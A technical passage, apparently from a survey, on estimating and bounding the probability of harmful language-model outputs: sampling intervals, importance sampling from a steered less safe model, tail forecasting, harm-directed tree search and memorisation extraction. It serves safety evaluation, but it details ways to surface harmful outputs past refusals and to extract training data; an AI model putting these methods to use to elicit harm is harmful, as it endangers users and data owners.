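If U is below the true value H, then a count of x or lower has a probability below α/2 under H, because low counts become rarer as the probability rises. The counts that put U below H all lie at the bottom of the range, so their total probability is also below α/2. The same argument applies to the lower limit, so the interval misses H with a probability of at most α, whatever H is. Nazeri and colleagues, who apply the method to harmful responses, point out that the limits are correct only up to this chosen confidence. Any particular interval either contains H or doesn't, and the 95% describes how often the procedure succeeds over many repetitions.

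With no harmful responses, the sum has a single term, (1 − U)ⁿ = α/2, so

U = 1 − (α/2)^(1/n).

Twenty harmless responses to x1 give an upper limit of about 0.17. An evaluator who needs only an upper limit can assign the whole error rate α to it, which changes the formula to 1 − α^(1/n) and lowers the limit to 0.14. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025), a paper on passing questions from one language model to another, derives this formula in an appendix. Both versions of the limit are in use, so anyone publishing a bound should specify which one it is.

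| Harmless responses, no harmful ones | Upper limit, two-sided 95% | Upper limit, one-sided 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.0037 | 0.0030 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000010 |

The one-sided limit is close to 3/n, so a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many samples. A limit of one in a million takes ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶), or about 3 million responses, with none harmful. If one of the 3 million is harmful, the limit rises to about 1.6 in a million. Probabilities this small matter for a popular service, because at a million queries a day, a harm probability of one in a million means one harmful response a day on average.

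After 1,000 harmless responses, the two-sided upper limit on the probability of a harmful response is 0.0037. By construction, if the true probability equaled that limit, a new batch of 1,000 would contain at least one harmful response 97.5% of the time. The record does not exclude probabilities just below the limit, so it gives little assurance to someone who plans to sample another 1,000 responses.

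### Harmful and harmless samples count differently

A single harmful sample proves, with no need for a confidence level, that the model can produce harmful output, however many harmless samples came before it. Harmless samples can only show, with a stated confidence, that harmful outputs are rare.

The difference is large in practice. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, without any jailbreak, on 313 harmful queries from the public test set StrongREJECT. For each query, it compared one greedy answer with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

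| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling also gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would produce at least one false alarm for about 63% of queries. The real error rate is probably lower, at least for Olmo-3's answers, because false alarms at that rate would have pushed Olmo-3's share well above 17.9%. Some of the rarest findings may still be labelling errors, and a person would have to read the flagged answers to confirm that each is a genuine witness.

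A harmful sample also gives a lower limit on H. If one response in 20 is harmful, the Clopper-Pearson lower limit is 0.0013 with 95% confidence. An evaluator who can read the token probabilities can instead multiply those of the harmful response, which gives a limit that is certain. For the toy response "Comply, harm", the certain limit is 0.030, well above the statistical one. For the earlier 200-token response, the certain limit is only 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the statistical limit is more than a million times higher. Direct sampling is therefore a serious baseline for any method that searches the generation tree.

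### What the interval assumes

The binomial formula requires each response to be an independent draw with the same probability of harm. If a service stores its answer and resends it whenever the question is repeated, a thousand identical answers amount to one draw. Sending all the requests in one conversation also breaks independence, since each answer becomes part of the context for the next. If the developer updates the model during the test, the count mixes two probabilities, and the interval may describe neither version.

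The evaluator must also fix the number of samples before looking at the results. Nazeri and colleagues plotted 99% intervals for one prompt as the samples accumulated. At temperature 0.7 they saw no harmful responses, and the lower limit stayed at zero. At temperature 1 they saw four, and the limits jumped after each one. If an evaluator watches such a plot and stops when the interval looks favorable, the 99% guarantee no longer holds.

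Choosing among finished tests causes the same problem. Suppose a prompt produces a harmful response with probability 0.2. A batch of 20 responses contains no harmful ones only about 1.2% of the time, so it should rarely produce a false upper limit of 0.17. But an evaluator who runs 100 batches has about a 69% chance of finding at least one harmless batch, and reporting only that batch would hide the harmful responses in the others. Someone who tries 100 system prompts and reports only the best result runs the same risk.

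One remedy is to divide the permitted error by the number of tests. For 100 prompts at a joint confidence of 95%, each prompt is tested at α = 0.0005, and a given one-sided limit then requires about 2.5 times as many harmless samples. Another remedy is to choose on one set of data and certify on another. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) tunes the instructions of models that screen for attacks. It generates candidate instructions from one part of the data, uses a second part only to certify and select them, and keeps a third for the final test. It applies the Clopper-Pearson limit to the share of attacks that the screening model misses, and it assumes that the attacks in the certification data are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

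### Importance sampling from a less safe model

Direct sampling wastes most of its effort on harmless responses. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution q, in which harmful responses are more common, and corrects for the change. Each harmful response y counts not as 1 but as the weight P(y | x) / q(y | x), and each harmless response counts as 0. The expected value is

Σ q(y | x) × P(y | x) / q(y | x), over all harmful y, which equals Σ P(y | x) = H(x).

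So the average is correct on expectation, provided that q can produce every harmful response that the original model can produce.

Suppose a less safe version of the toy model chooses Refuse or Comply with probability 0.5 each. After Refuse, it chooses stop or "but" with probability 0.5 each. After Comply, it behaves like the original.

| Harmful response to x1 | Original probability | Less safe version | Weight |
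|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, "but", harm | 0.019 | 0.25 | 0.076 |
| Comply, harm | 0.030 | 0.30 | 0.100 |

More than half of the samples are now harmful, and the expected value is still 0.25 × 0.076 + 0.30 × 0.100 = 0.049. The variance of a single sample falls from 0.047 to 0.002, so importance sampling needs about 1/23 as many samples for the same precision.

Angell and colleagues build the less safe version by activation steering. They average the model's internal activations on harmful examples and on harmless ones, then use the difference between the two averages to push the model away from refusing. If they push too hard, the model produces harmful text that the original would almost never write, which makes the weights erratic. They therefore mix the steered model's token probabilities with the original's and switch back to the original model after a certain number of tokens. They choose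 the strength of the push, the mixture and the switching point by an automatic search over 10% of the queries.

With 1,000 samples per query, their estimates mostly agreed with direct estimates from 10,000 samples. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and say 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, which they tested on two models with 20 leading questions per trait.

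The comparison is weakest for rare harmful answers, where the method would be most useful. Angell and colleagues leave out queries for which direct sampling found no harmful answers, because these have no reference value. The reference values near the bottom of the range are also rough. Ten harmful answers in 10,000, for example, give a 95% interval from 0.00048 to 0.0018. An estimate such as 5.0 × 10⁻¹², which they report for Phi-4 on one query, has no independent check. For the same query, their estimate for Qwen2.5-7B is exactly 0, probably because the steered model never gave a harmful answer during the test. The true value cannot be 0 if the software samples without truncation.

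For example, a less safe version of the toy model might nearly always comply and take the path through "but" with a probability of only 0.0001. The weight for that path is 190. About nine in ten runs of 1,000 samples don't include the path, and their estimates are close to 0.030. When the path appears once, the estimate rises by 0.19. The average over many runs is still 0.049, but the estimate from a typical run is too low, and nothing in its samples reveals the error.

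Importance sampling therefore gives an estimate, and Nazeri and colleagues classify it that way, but it can also provide a weak guarantee. By Markov's inequality, an average of non-negative importance weights exceeds 20 times its expected value at most 5% of the time. One twentieth of the estimate is thus a valid lower limit on the harm probability with 95% confidence, as long as the evaluator computes the importance weights exactly and chooses q before drawing the samples. An upper limit is harder to derive because, without a known maximum for the importance weights, a path that the samples missed could account for much of the harm probability. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so most outside users of commercial models cannot use it.

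### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A developer may care less about one prompt than about the worst of the many prompts that users will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to predict this worst case from a small test. They start with each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that a response shows the behaviour in question. When the behaviour is harm, this is the harm probability H(x).

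Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions −ln(−ln Q(n)) increases linearly with ln n. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten largest elicitation probabilities in the test, transformed in this way, and extend it to larger n. On that line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. If the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the factor is 2/3, and the forecast is about 0.002 for the worst in 10,000 and about 0.017 for the worst in 100,000.

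For the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which had not had safety training.

Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the data. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, which would make the method a poor basis for a claim about any single substance. The direction of the errors is more reassuring, since the method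 underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

Most of these forecasts use a stand-in for harm. To save computing time, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, or of one keyword in it, rather than the probability of any useful answer. They also ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 10,000 prompts and 100 to 500 sampled answers per prompt, counting any answer that contained the keyword. The average error in this experiment was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would exceed a probability of 0.5. Jones and colleagues excluded substances for which a prompt in the small test had already passed 0.5, because no forecast was needed for those.

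The result is an estimate with no proven bound on its error. It assumes that the test is large enough for the extreme prompts to follow the straight line, and the line is fitted to only ten points. It also assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distribution changes, and they note that real attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. Their longest extrapolations covered three orders of magnitude, so a forecast from a thousand test prompts to billions of real ones would go well beyond what they checked.

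### Very small probabilities over random inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a related problem in which the model always picks its most probable token and only the input is random. The goal is to estimate how often a random input makes one particular token the most probable next token. Wu and Hilton chose tokens for which this probability lies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and they allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model, too few for direct sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

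The models had only one, two or four layers, so the researchers could measure the true values by running 2³² random inputs, or about 4.3 billion, for each of eight input distributions. Each distribution draws the tokens of an input independently, for example from Spanish text or from pieces of Python code. Even in a sample this large, a token at the bottom of the range, with a probability of 10⁻⁹, would appear only about four times.

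Two of their methods use importance sampling over inputs: they use gradients to find replacement tokens that raise the target token's logit, sample inputs with those tokens more often, and reweight the results to correct for the oversampling. Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, can estimate the probability without finding an input that produces the target token. It records the activations just before the output layer for n ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This gives n² artificial activations from n runs, and the estimate is the share of them that would make the model output the target token. The recombination is valid only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts aren't always independent.

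Importance sampling gave the most accurate results, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search for examples, because search can fail completely. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is practically impossible, but anyone can estimate the hash's probability by treating the function as random. Search could also fail to find a rare trigger that makes an otherwise well-behaved model misbehave.

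Parulekar and Liu (2026) re-evaluated the methods on the same small models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, and their results make the accuracy look less settled. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The original scoring formula is undefined at zero, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a curve they fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those probabilities in a real application.

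They propose a score that remains finite at zero and a new estimator based on splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, just as a probability of 10⁻⁹ is the product of nine probabilities of 0.1. At each stage, the estimator keeps the artificial activations that come closest to producing the target token and generates variations of them. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method was the most accurate for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition for the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalized much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating is the safer error for a safety claim, but this tendency doesn't prove an upper limit on the probability.

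All of these methods produce estimates. The splitting method is unbiased in its ideal form, but in practice it draws activations from a fitted distribution that differs from the real one. The experiments also test outputs very different from the harms that worry developers. They cover single tokens in tiny models, and Wu and Hilton note that a filter could easily remove a dangerous single token.

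### Certificates for a distribution of prompts

Clopper-Pearson intervals can also cover random prompts, with a guarantee instead of an estimate. The evaluator specifies a distribution D over prompts, draws a prompt, generates one response and labels it, then repeats the process with a new prompt. Each label is an independent draw with the probability

H(D) = Σ D(x) H(x), over all prompts x,

so the interval applies to H(D) without any change. For the earlier mix of one x1 user to nine x2 users, H(D) is 0.0049. A thousand responses to x2 alone would never reveal the problem, whereas a thousand prompts drawn from D would yield about five harmful responses. Drawing many responses to each of a few prompts is a poor substitute, because responses to the same prompt are not independent evidence about D.

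Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, use this approach for social bias. They draw sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, and their certificate gives high-confidence upper and lower limits on the probability that the responses to such a set are unbiased. The randomness comes from a prefix placed before each prompt, for which they try random tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks, and small changes to a jailbreak's internal representation. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the same work, explains why they don't attempt to cover every input. Prompts vary so much that a few will always produce a biased answer, so a guarantee about all prompts would be false, and it is more useful to measure how common such answers are.

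Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, extend this to conversations with several turns, in which an attacker can approach a dangerous subject gradually. They argue that existing tests use fixed sequences of attacks and lack statistical guarantees. Their method builds a graph that links questions of similar meaning, and a random path through the graph becomes the user's side of a conversation. In the most advanced setting, the next question depends on the path so far, which imitates an attacker steering towards a harmful target. According to a short account of the project, also titled *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, a ChatGPT-based judge labels the responses. The Clopper-Pearson method then gives a confidence interval for the probability of harmful output under the chosen distribution of conversations. The interval remains valid when the path adapts within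 a conversation, as long as each whole conversation is drawn independently.

For the worst model, Wang and colleagues report a certified lower limit as high as 70%. This is much stronger evidence than a single successful jailbreak because it means, with high confidence, that most conversations from that distribution lead to a catastrophic response. The graph consists of questions meant to draw out dangerous answers, so the limit doesn't apply to ordinary conversations.

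A certificate is therefore hard to interpret without an exact description of its distribution. *Lumos* (2025) offers a programming language for writing such descriptions. A short program generates the random prompts and states the confidence level and the number of samples. The same statistical step can also be applied to limits calculated separately for each prompt, as Wadhwa and colleagues do.

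*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) shows that a certificate for one set of prompts may not hold for another, though it concerns wrong answers rather than harmful ones. A small model answers a question only if its stated confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise passes the question on. The aim is an error rate of at most 20% among the questions it answers. Qwen2.5-7B was certified by the Clopper-Pearson test on ARC, a set of school science questions, and its error rate on fresh ARC questions was 10.8%, within the limit. With a threshold set on ARC, the same model had an error rate of 30.8% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama-3.1-8B, which had not passed the test on ARC, reached 49.6% on TruthfulQA, while Qwen2.5-14B exceeded the limit by only 1.3 percentage points.

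An attacker makes this mismatch as large as possible by choosing the prompt most likely to cause harm, while the certificate limits only the average over D. Suppose D contains 10,000 equally likely prompts, of which one always leads to harm and the others never do. H(D) is then 0.0001, and a test of 1,000 random prompts misses the bad one about 90% of the time. An attacker who knows that prompt gets a harmful response every time.

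Ordinary users can also make a harmful answer much more likely just by rewording the tested prompt. Angell and colleagues asked xAI's Grok-3 for 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful queries, without trying to get around the models' refusals, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version. For Phi-4, the estimate was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ for the query "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" and 0.19 for the most harmful of its 25 rewordings, "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" The smaller probability is too low for them to have checked by direct sampling, but they did sample answers to the most harmful rewordings and found harm as quickly as expected from the estimates.

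## Searching part of the generation tree

Random sampling finds harmful responses only as often as the model, or a less safe stand-in, generates them. An evaluator who can read the token probabilities can instead search the generation tree for harmful responses and add up their probabilities. The total is a sound lower bound on the prompt's harm probability, meaning it never exceeds the true value. The bound needs no confidence level and holds even if the search covered only a tiny part of the tree.

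### Why a partial sum is a valid bound

Let S be a set of different token sequences, each a complete harmful response to prompt x. One run of the model produces exactly one response, so no run can produce two members of S. The probability that a run produces some member of S is therefore the sum of their probabilities, and since all of them are harmful,

Σ P(s | x), over all s in S, ≤ H(x).

The argument doesn't depend on how the evaluator found the responses. They could come from a careful search, a user's complaint, another model or a lucky guess. If the same response turns up twice, it counts only once.

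A search usually stops extending a partial response as soon as it is harmful, and counts the probability of every response that begins with it. This requires that every continuation of a harmful beginning is also harmful, which is the condition Nazeri and colleagues place on the harm oracle. It also requires that no member of S is the beginning of another. Suppose an oracle for the toy model labels "Refuse, but" harmful. That beginning has probability 0.019, and so does the longer response "Refuse, but, harm". Counting both, together with the 0.030 for "Comply, harm", would give 0.068, which is above the true harm probability of 0.049.

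### Scoring a text that is already known

In the simplest case, S contains one text that the evaluator already has, so the model doesn't need to generate anything. The evaluator gives the model the prompt and the text together, and a single pass produces a distribution for the next token at every position. The evaluator applies the decoding rule to each distribution, looks up the probability of the token that comes next in the text, and multiplies these probabilities.

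Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, use this method to study how easily a model repeats its training data. The usual test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training document and checks whether greedy decoding reproduces the next 50. In one example, the open-weight model Pythia 12B reproduced 36 tokens and then chose a wrong one, because the correct token was only the second most probable. The usual test would count this as a failure, but under top-k sampling with k = 40, the model produces the exact text with probability 16.2%.

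This probability also gives the number of attempts that an attacker needs. If a text has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a chance of at least c requires

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

When p = 0.162, the text appears after about six attempts on average, and 17 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula against 1,000 real samples for each of 250 texts, and the results agreed.

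Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of 10,000 emails from the training data of Pythia 2.8B, but an attacker could extract up to 9.04% with enough attempts. The greedy test can also rank two models incorrectly. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from the similar-sized GPT-Neo 1.3B, but the probabilities showed that GPT-Neo leaked more for every number of attempts.

An attacker with few attempts might extract fewer emails than the greedy test suggests. If an email counts as extracted only when success is 99.9% certain, the attacker needs more than 169 attempts per email to approach the greedy rate of 1.3%. Comparisons between greedy and sampled results therefore depend on the number of attempts and the required chance of success.

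Hayes and colleagues suggest applying the same measurement to harmful texts. This would give a valid lower bound on the harm probability, but probably a very low one, because memorised text is unusual. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a 50-token passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which requires a geometric mean of about 0.87 per token. Across 200 books and 14 open-weight models, they found that most models had not memorised most of the books. However, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few, including the first *Harry Potter* novel, which it could reproduce almost word for word from the opening words. A model that composes a harmful answer afresh can phrase it in many ways, so each exact wording will usually have a far lower probability than a memorised passage.

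### Adding up many versions of one text

Even for memorised text, a single wording can account for less than half the probability of producing the passage or a close variant. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*, again with top-k sampling at k = 40. Under the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 1, the exact continuation of one passage has probability 0.1431, and two slightly different versions have probabilities 0.1477 and 0.0671. The three are distinct sequences of the same length, so their probabilities add, and the model produces one of them with probability 0.3579.

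For a 50-token text and a vocabulary of 32,000, more than 10¹² sequences differ from the original in at most two tokens, which is far too many to score. The 2026 paper therefore uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial responses, in this case 20. At each step, the algorithm extends each partial response with each of the 40 tokens that the decoding rule allows, then keeps the 20 most probable results. After the last token, it keeps all 800 candidates, selects those within five token edits of the original, and adds up their probabilities. For the *Gatsby* passage, the bound rises to 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text.

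The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples, whereas Cooper and colleagues estimate that random sampling needs about 100,000 samples to measure a probability of 0.001 reliably. For another passage, the beam search gave a lower bound of about 0.01, which was 89.4% of the average estimate from 10,000 samples, so it missed little of the probability.

Beam search works well here because a memorised text follows the model's first choice at nearly every step. Any token other than the most probable one has a probability of at most one half, so a response with ten such tokens has a probability of at most 1/1,024, which is below 0.001. A 50-token response with a probability of at least 0.001 can therefore depart from the model's first choice at most nine times, and a search that follows the most probable paths is likely to find it.

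The most probable paths of a model with safety training are mostly refusals, so a search that follows them can miss harmful answers. On the toy model, a beam search that keeps one partial response would choose Refuse, discard Comply and end with a lower bound of zero, which would be correct but provide no information about harm.

The results on *The Great Gatsby* also show that testing only one exact wording can be misleading. For Llama 2 70B, Cooper and colleagues found 1,606 passages whose exact text fell below the 0.1% threshold but whose near copies together exceeded it. In 1,289 of these, the decoding rule gave the exact text a probability of zero. The near copies had an average total probability of 0.086 and a maximum of 0.863. Typical differences included the spacing around a dash. Someone testing only for the exact wording would have concluded that the model could not produce the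 passage, although it would have produced practically the same text in as many as six out of seven runs.

### Steering the search towards harm

Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful responses without a target text. They use the model's internal activations to decide which branches to examine. For the prompt under test, they first obtain 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses from a model without safety restrictions. They then compare the tested model's average activations on the two groups. With m₁ for the harmful average and m₀ for the harmless one, the harm direction is

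v = (m₁ − m₀) / |m₁ − m₀|.

Unlike Angell and colleagues, who push their model along a similar direction, Nazeri and colleagues use it only to rank partial responses. Each partial response y gets a fitness score:

f(y) = (b / length(y) + Σ cos(v, rₗ(y))) × P(y | x), with the sum over the model's layers l.

Here rₗ(y) is the model's activation vector after layer l, and the cosine measures how closely it points in the harm direction. The positive constant b lets the search explore short responses even when their cosines are negative. The factor P(y | x) keeps the search away from branches that could add almost nothing to the bound.

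The search then builds the tree as follows:

1. It starts with the empty response, which has probability one, and a lower bound of zero.
2. It selects the unexpanded partial response with the highest fitness score and runs the model on it, applying the chosen temperature and top-k rule.
3. It creates a new partial response for each allowed token and multiplies the old probability by that token's probability.
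4. It sends each new partial response to the harm oracle. If the label is harmful, it adds the probability to the bound and does not expand that response further. Otherwise, it computes a fitness score and keeps the response for later.
5. After spending half the budget in this way, it uses the other half to extend the most promising partial responses with the most probable token at each step, until they become harmful or reach the length limit.

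The lower bound remains valid even when the fitness score is bad, though it can be too low to be useful. Suppose the budget for the toy prompt x1 allows only two runs of the model. The first run reveals Refuse and Comply. If the score favours Comply, the second run reveals the harmful answer, and the bound is 0.030. If the harm direction was computed with the wrong sign, the search might choose Refuse, find stop and "but", and end with a bound of zero. Both bounds are valid because they are below the true value of 0.049. Nazeri and colleagues stress that the bound's validity does not depend on the score, because research on harm directions is empirical and does not guarantee that the direction is right.

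The lower bound is guaranteed only if the software never counts the same probability twice. The published pseudocode for step 5 doesn't remove a response after counting it as harmful, so a program that followed it literally could select that response again, add another token and count much of the same probability a second time. An implementation has to remove the response, as the pseudocode for step 4 does. This is easy to fix, but an auditor should check that the actual software removes the response.

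In one experiment, the search found an odd opening token that was always among the ten most probable but still had a low probability, so a modest number of random samples would almost certainly have missed it. Once the model had produced this token, harmful answers followed, as they do after Comply in the toy model.

### What a very small bound means

In the comparison with sampling, each method could generate 1,000 tokens in total. One experiment used Llama 3.2 3B and a request about explosives that stated a violent purpose. The oracle was the same string match as in the Phi-4 experiment, and the software used top-k sampling with k = 10. Random sampling found no harmful responses at any temperature, so its lower bound was always zero. The last column shows the search's bound multiplied by a billion.

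| Temperature | Lower bound from search | Upper limit from sampling (95%) | Minimum expected harmful responses per billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.038 | 0.0000000004 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.042 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.047 | 78 |
| 0.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.049 | 595 |
| 1.0 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.052 | 425 |

At temperature 0.8, the bound proves that, on average, at least one response in about 1.7 million is harmful. An attacker could send that many queries with an automated script, but an ordinary user would not notice a rate that low. At temperature 0.2, the bound proves little more than that harm is possible, like the earlier bound for Phi-4. Cooper and colleagues similarly argue in their study of books that the real copyright risk may be limited if reproducing a passage once takes thousands of prompts, even though the probability is high enough to prove memorisation.

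At temperature 0.8, the true value could lie between 6 × 10⁻⁷ and about 0.05, a range of nearly five orders of magnitude. The lower bound is smaller at temperature 1.0 than at 0.8, but this isn't evidence that the model is safer at 1.0, because the search may have found a smaller share of the harmful responses there.

Two other experiments show how far the search's estimate can fall below the true value. Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for ways to rob a bank and, separately, about breaking into a wireless network. At temperature 1, the model gave harmful responses to both requests often enough for a small sample to include some.

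| Request and decoding rule | Share of samples that were harmful | Lower limit from sampling (95%) | Lower bound from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank robbery, k = 10 | 8.6% | 0.024 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Wireless network, k = 20 | 10% | 0.027 | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

For the wireless network, the limit from sampling is almost 50 trillion times higher than the limit from the search. The search found harmful responses, but many opened with a long disclaimer before the oracle's banned word appeared, so each exact wording was extremely improbable. The harm was spread over an enormous number of wordings, and the search could add up only a few. Sampling handles this case well because a sample counts as harmful whatever its wording. The search is more useful for rare harm that follows from a few improbable early tokens.

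The comparison with sampling is also uneven, although both methods had the same budget of 1,000 tokens. An upper limit of 0.038 corresponds to 95 harmless responses, so the sampling test was very small and the model's answers averaged only about ten tokens. The search's fitness score requires activations for every new partial response, which takes up to ten passes through the model at k = 10, but the published pseudocode counts only one against the budget. The search also needs more calls to the oracle and 128 example responses. Even a tenfold difference in computation would not explain the result at temperature 0.8, where a sampler would need an average of 1.7 million responses to find a harmful one if the bound were the true value. But the difference matters for anyone choosing between the methods when harm is less rare.

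All these bounds apply to the temperature and top-k rule in use, not to the model's raw probabilities. To convert a top-k bound into one for untruncated sampling at the same temperature, an evaluator has to multiply each path's probability, at every step, by the total probability of the allowed tokens before rescaling. If the ten allowed tokens had a total probability of 0.98 at each of 50 steps, a path would keep about 36% of its top-k probability. A bound for k = 10 also does not automatically hold for k = 20, because the probability is spread over more tokens. In the explosives experiment at temperature 0.8, the bound for k = 20 was 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, less than half the bound for k = 10.

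### Model checking a truncated tree

An evaluator can also cut the tree down by a fixed rule and analyse everything that remains, instead of choosing promising branches one at a time. Gross and colleagues do this with a tool called LLMchecker. At each partial response, the tool adds possible next tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability is at least α or it has kept k tokens. Suppose the five most probable tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02. With α = 0.9 and k = 5, the tool keeps three tokens, with a total of 0.93. With k = 2, it keeps two, with a total of 0.85, which is below α.

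Gross and colleagues chose this rule after examining how models distribute probability among tokens on 153 prompts. For Google's Gemma models, the three most probable tokens had a combined probability of more than 90% on average. Llama 2 spread its probability more widely, so reaching a similar total took more tokens.

In a Markov chain, the probabilities leaving each state must add up to one, so the tool assigns the probability of the discarded tokens to an extra terminal state, which the process never leaves. Kapoor and colleagues, who build on this design, call this state "unknown". A model checker finds the probability of reaching a harmful output without entering "unknown".

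The calculation works backwards from the ends of the tree. A harmful end has the value 1, and a harmless or unknown one has the value 0. The value of any earlier state is

V(s) = Σ P(t | s) × V(t), over all kept next states t.

In the full toy tree for x1, the value after Comply is 0.6 and the value after Refuse is 0.02. The value at the root is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.049, the exact harm probability. If the rule discards "but", its probability of 0.019 goes to "unknown", the value after Refuse falls to zero, and the value at the root falls to 0.030. Discarding a branch can only lower the result, so the result is still a sound lower bound.

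Rescaling the kept branches' probabilities to sum to 1 would destroy this property. If a search kept only the Comply branch and rescaled its probability from 0.05 to 1, the harm probability would appear to be 0.6, more than twelve times the true value. Gross and colleagues considered rescaling but decided against it to stay close to the probabilities that the model computes. Rescaling is correct only when it is part of the decoding rule, as in top-k sampling. Even then, a search must not rescale again after dropping further branches to save time. The beam search in the 2026 memorisation paper correctly rescales only over the 40 tokens that the decoding rule allows, not over the 20 partial responses that it keeps.

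Model checking a truncated tree is slow for anything but very short texts. For Mistral-7B, LLMchecker examined five-token continuations of a sentence about a player who won, with α = 0.8 and k = 15, and looked for words that lean male or female. The tree for the male case had 255,085 states, and building and checking it took more than 13 hours. The probability of a continuation that leans male was 0.0365, compared with 0.0030 for one that leans female. Gross and colleagues conclude that the model is biased towards men, which is correct for the truncated tree. But the two figures are only lower bounds for the model itself, and even a large difference between them doesn't prove which true probability is larger, because the discarded branches could add more to either one.

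### How much of the tree is left

Kapoor and colleagues give a condition that guarantees the truncated tree retains a minimum share of the probability. If the combined probability of the kept tokens reaches the threshold α at every expanded partial response, each step retains at least a fraction α of the probability that reached it. After L steps, the tree retains at least α^L.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the output gets longer. With α = 0.99, the search is guaranteed to retain 0.92 of the probability for eight tokens, 0.28 for 128 tokens and less than 0.01 for 500. To retain 99% over 500 tokens, α would have to be about 0.99998, and the search would then keep so many branches that nobody could enumerate the tree. For the five-token experiment on Mistral-7B, α = 0.8 guarantees only 0.33, even if the limit on the number of tokens never takes effect.

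The guarantee fails when the limit of k tokens takes effect before the total reaches α. Kapoor and colleagues set α to 0.99 but k to 2, so for the guarantee to hold, the two most probable tokens would need a combined probability of at least 0.99 at every point in the tree. This may be true inside a standard refusal, but is unlikely everywhere. If the two tokens had a total of 0.9 at each of the eight steps, the tree would retain only 43% of the probability. The evaluator can calculate the exact amount retained by adding up the probabilities at the ends of all retained branches, harmful and harmless.

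Without that amount, a low harmful total provides no assurance. LLMchecker gave a probability of 0.0000 for gendered continuations from two models, but their trees had only 11 and 94 states. Gross and colleagues note that these models did not produce useful output for the sentence. They also say that a result of zero can verify that a model shows no bias within the truncated process. That restriction is essential because truncation can remove all the harmful ends from a tree.

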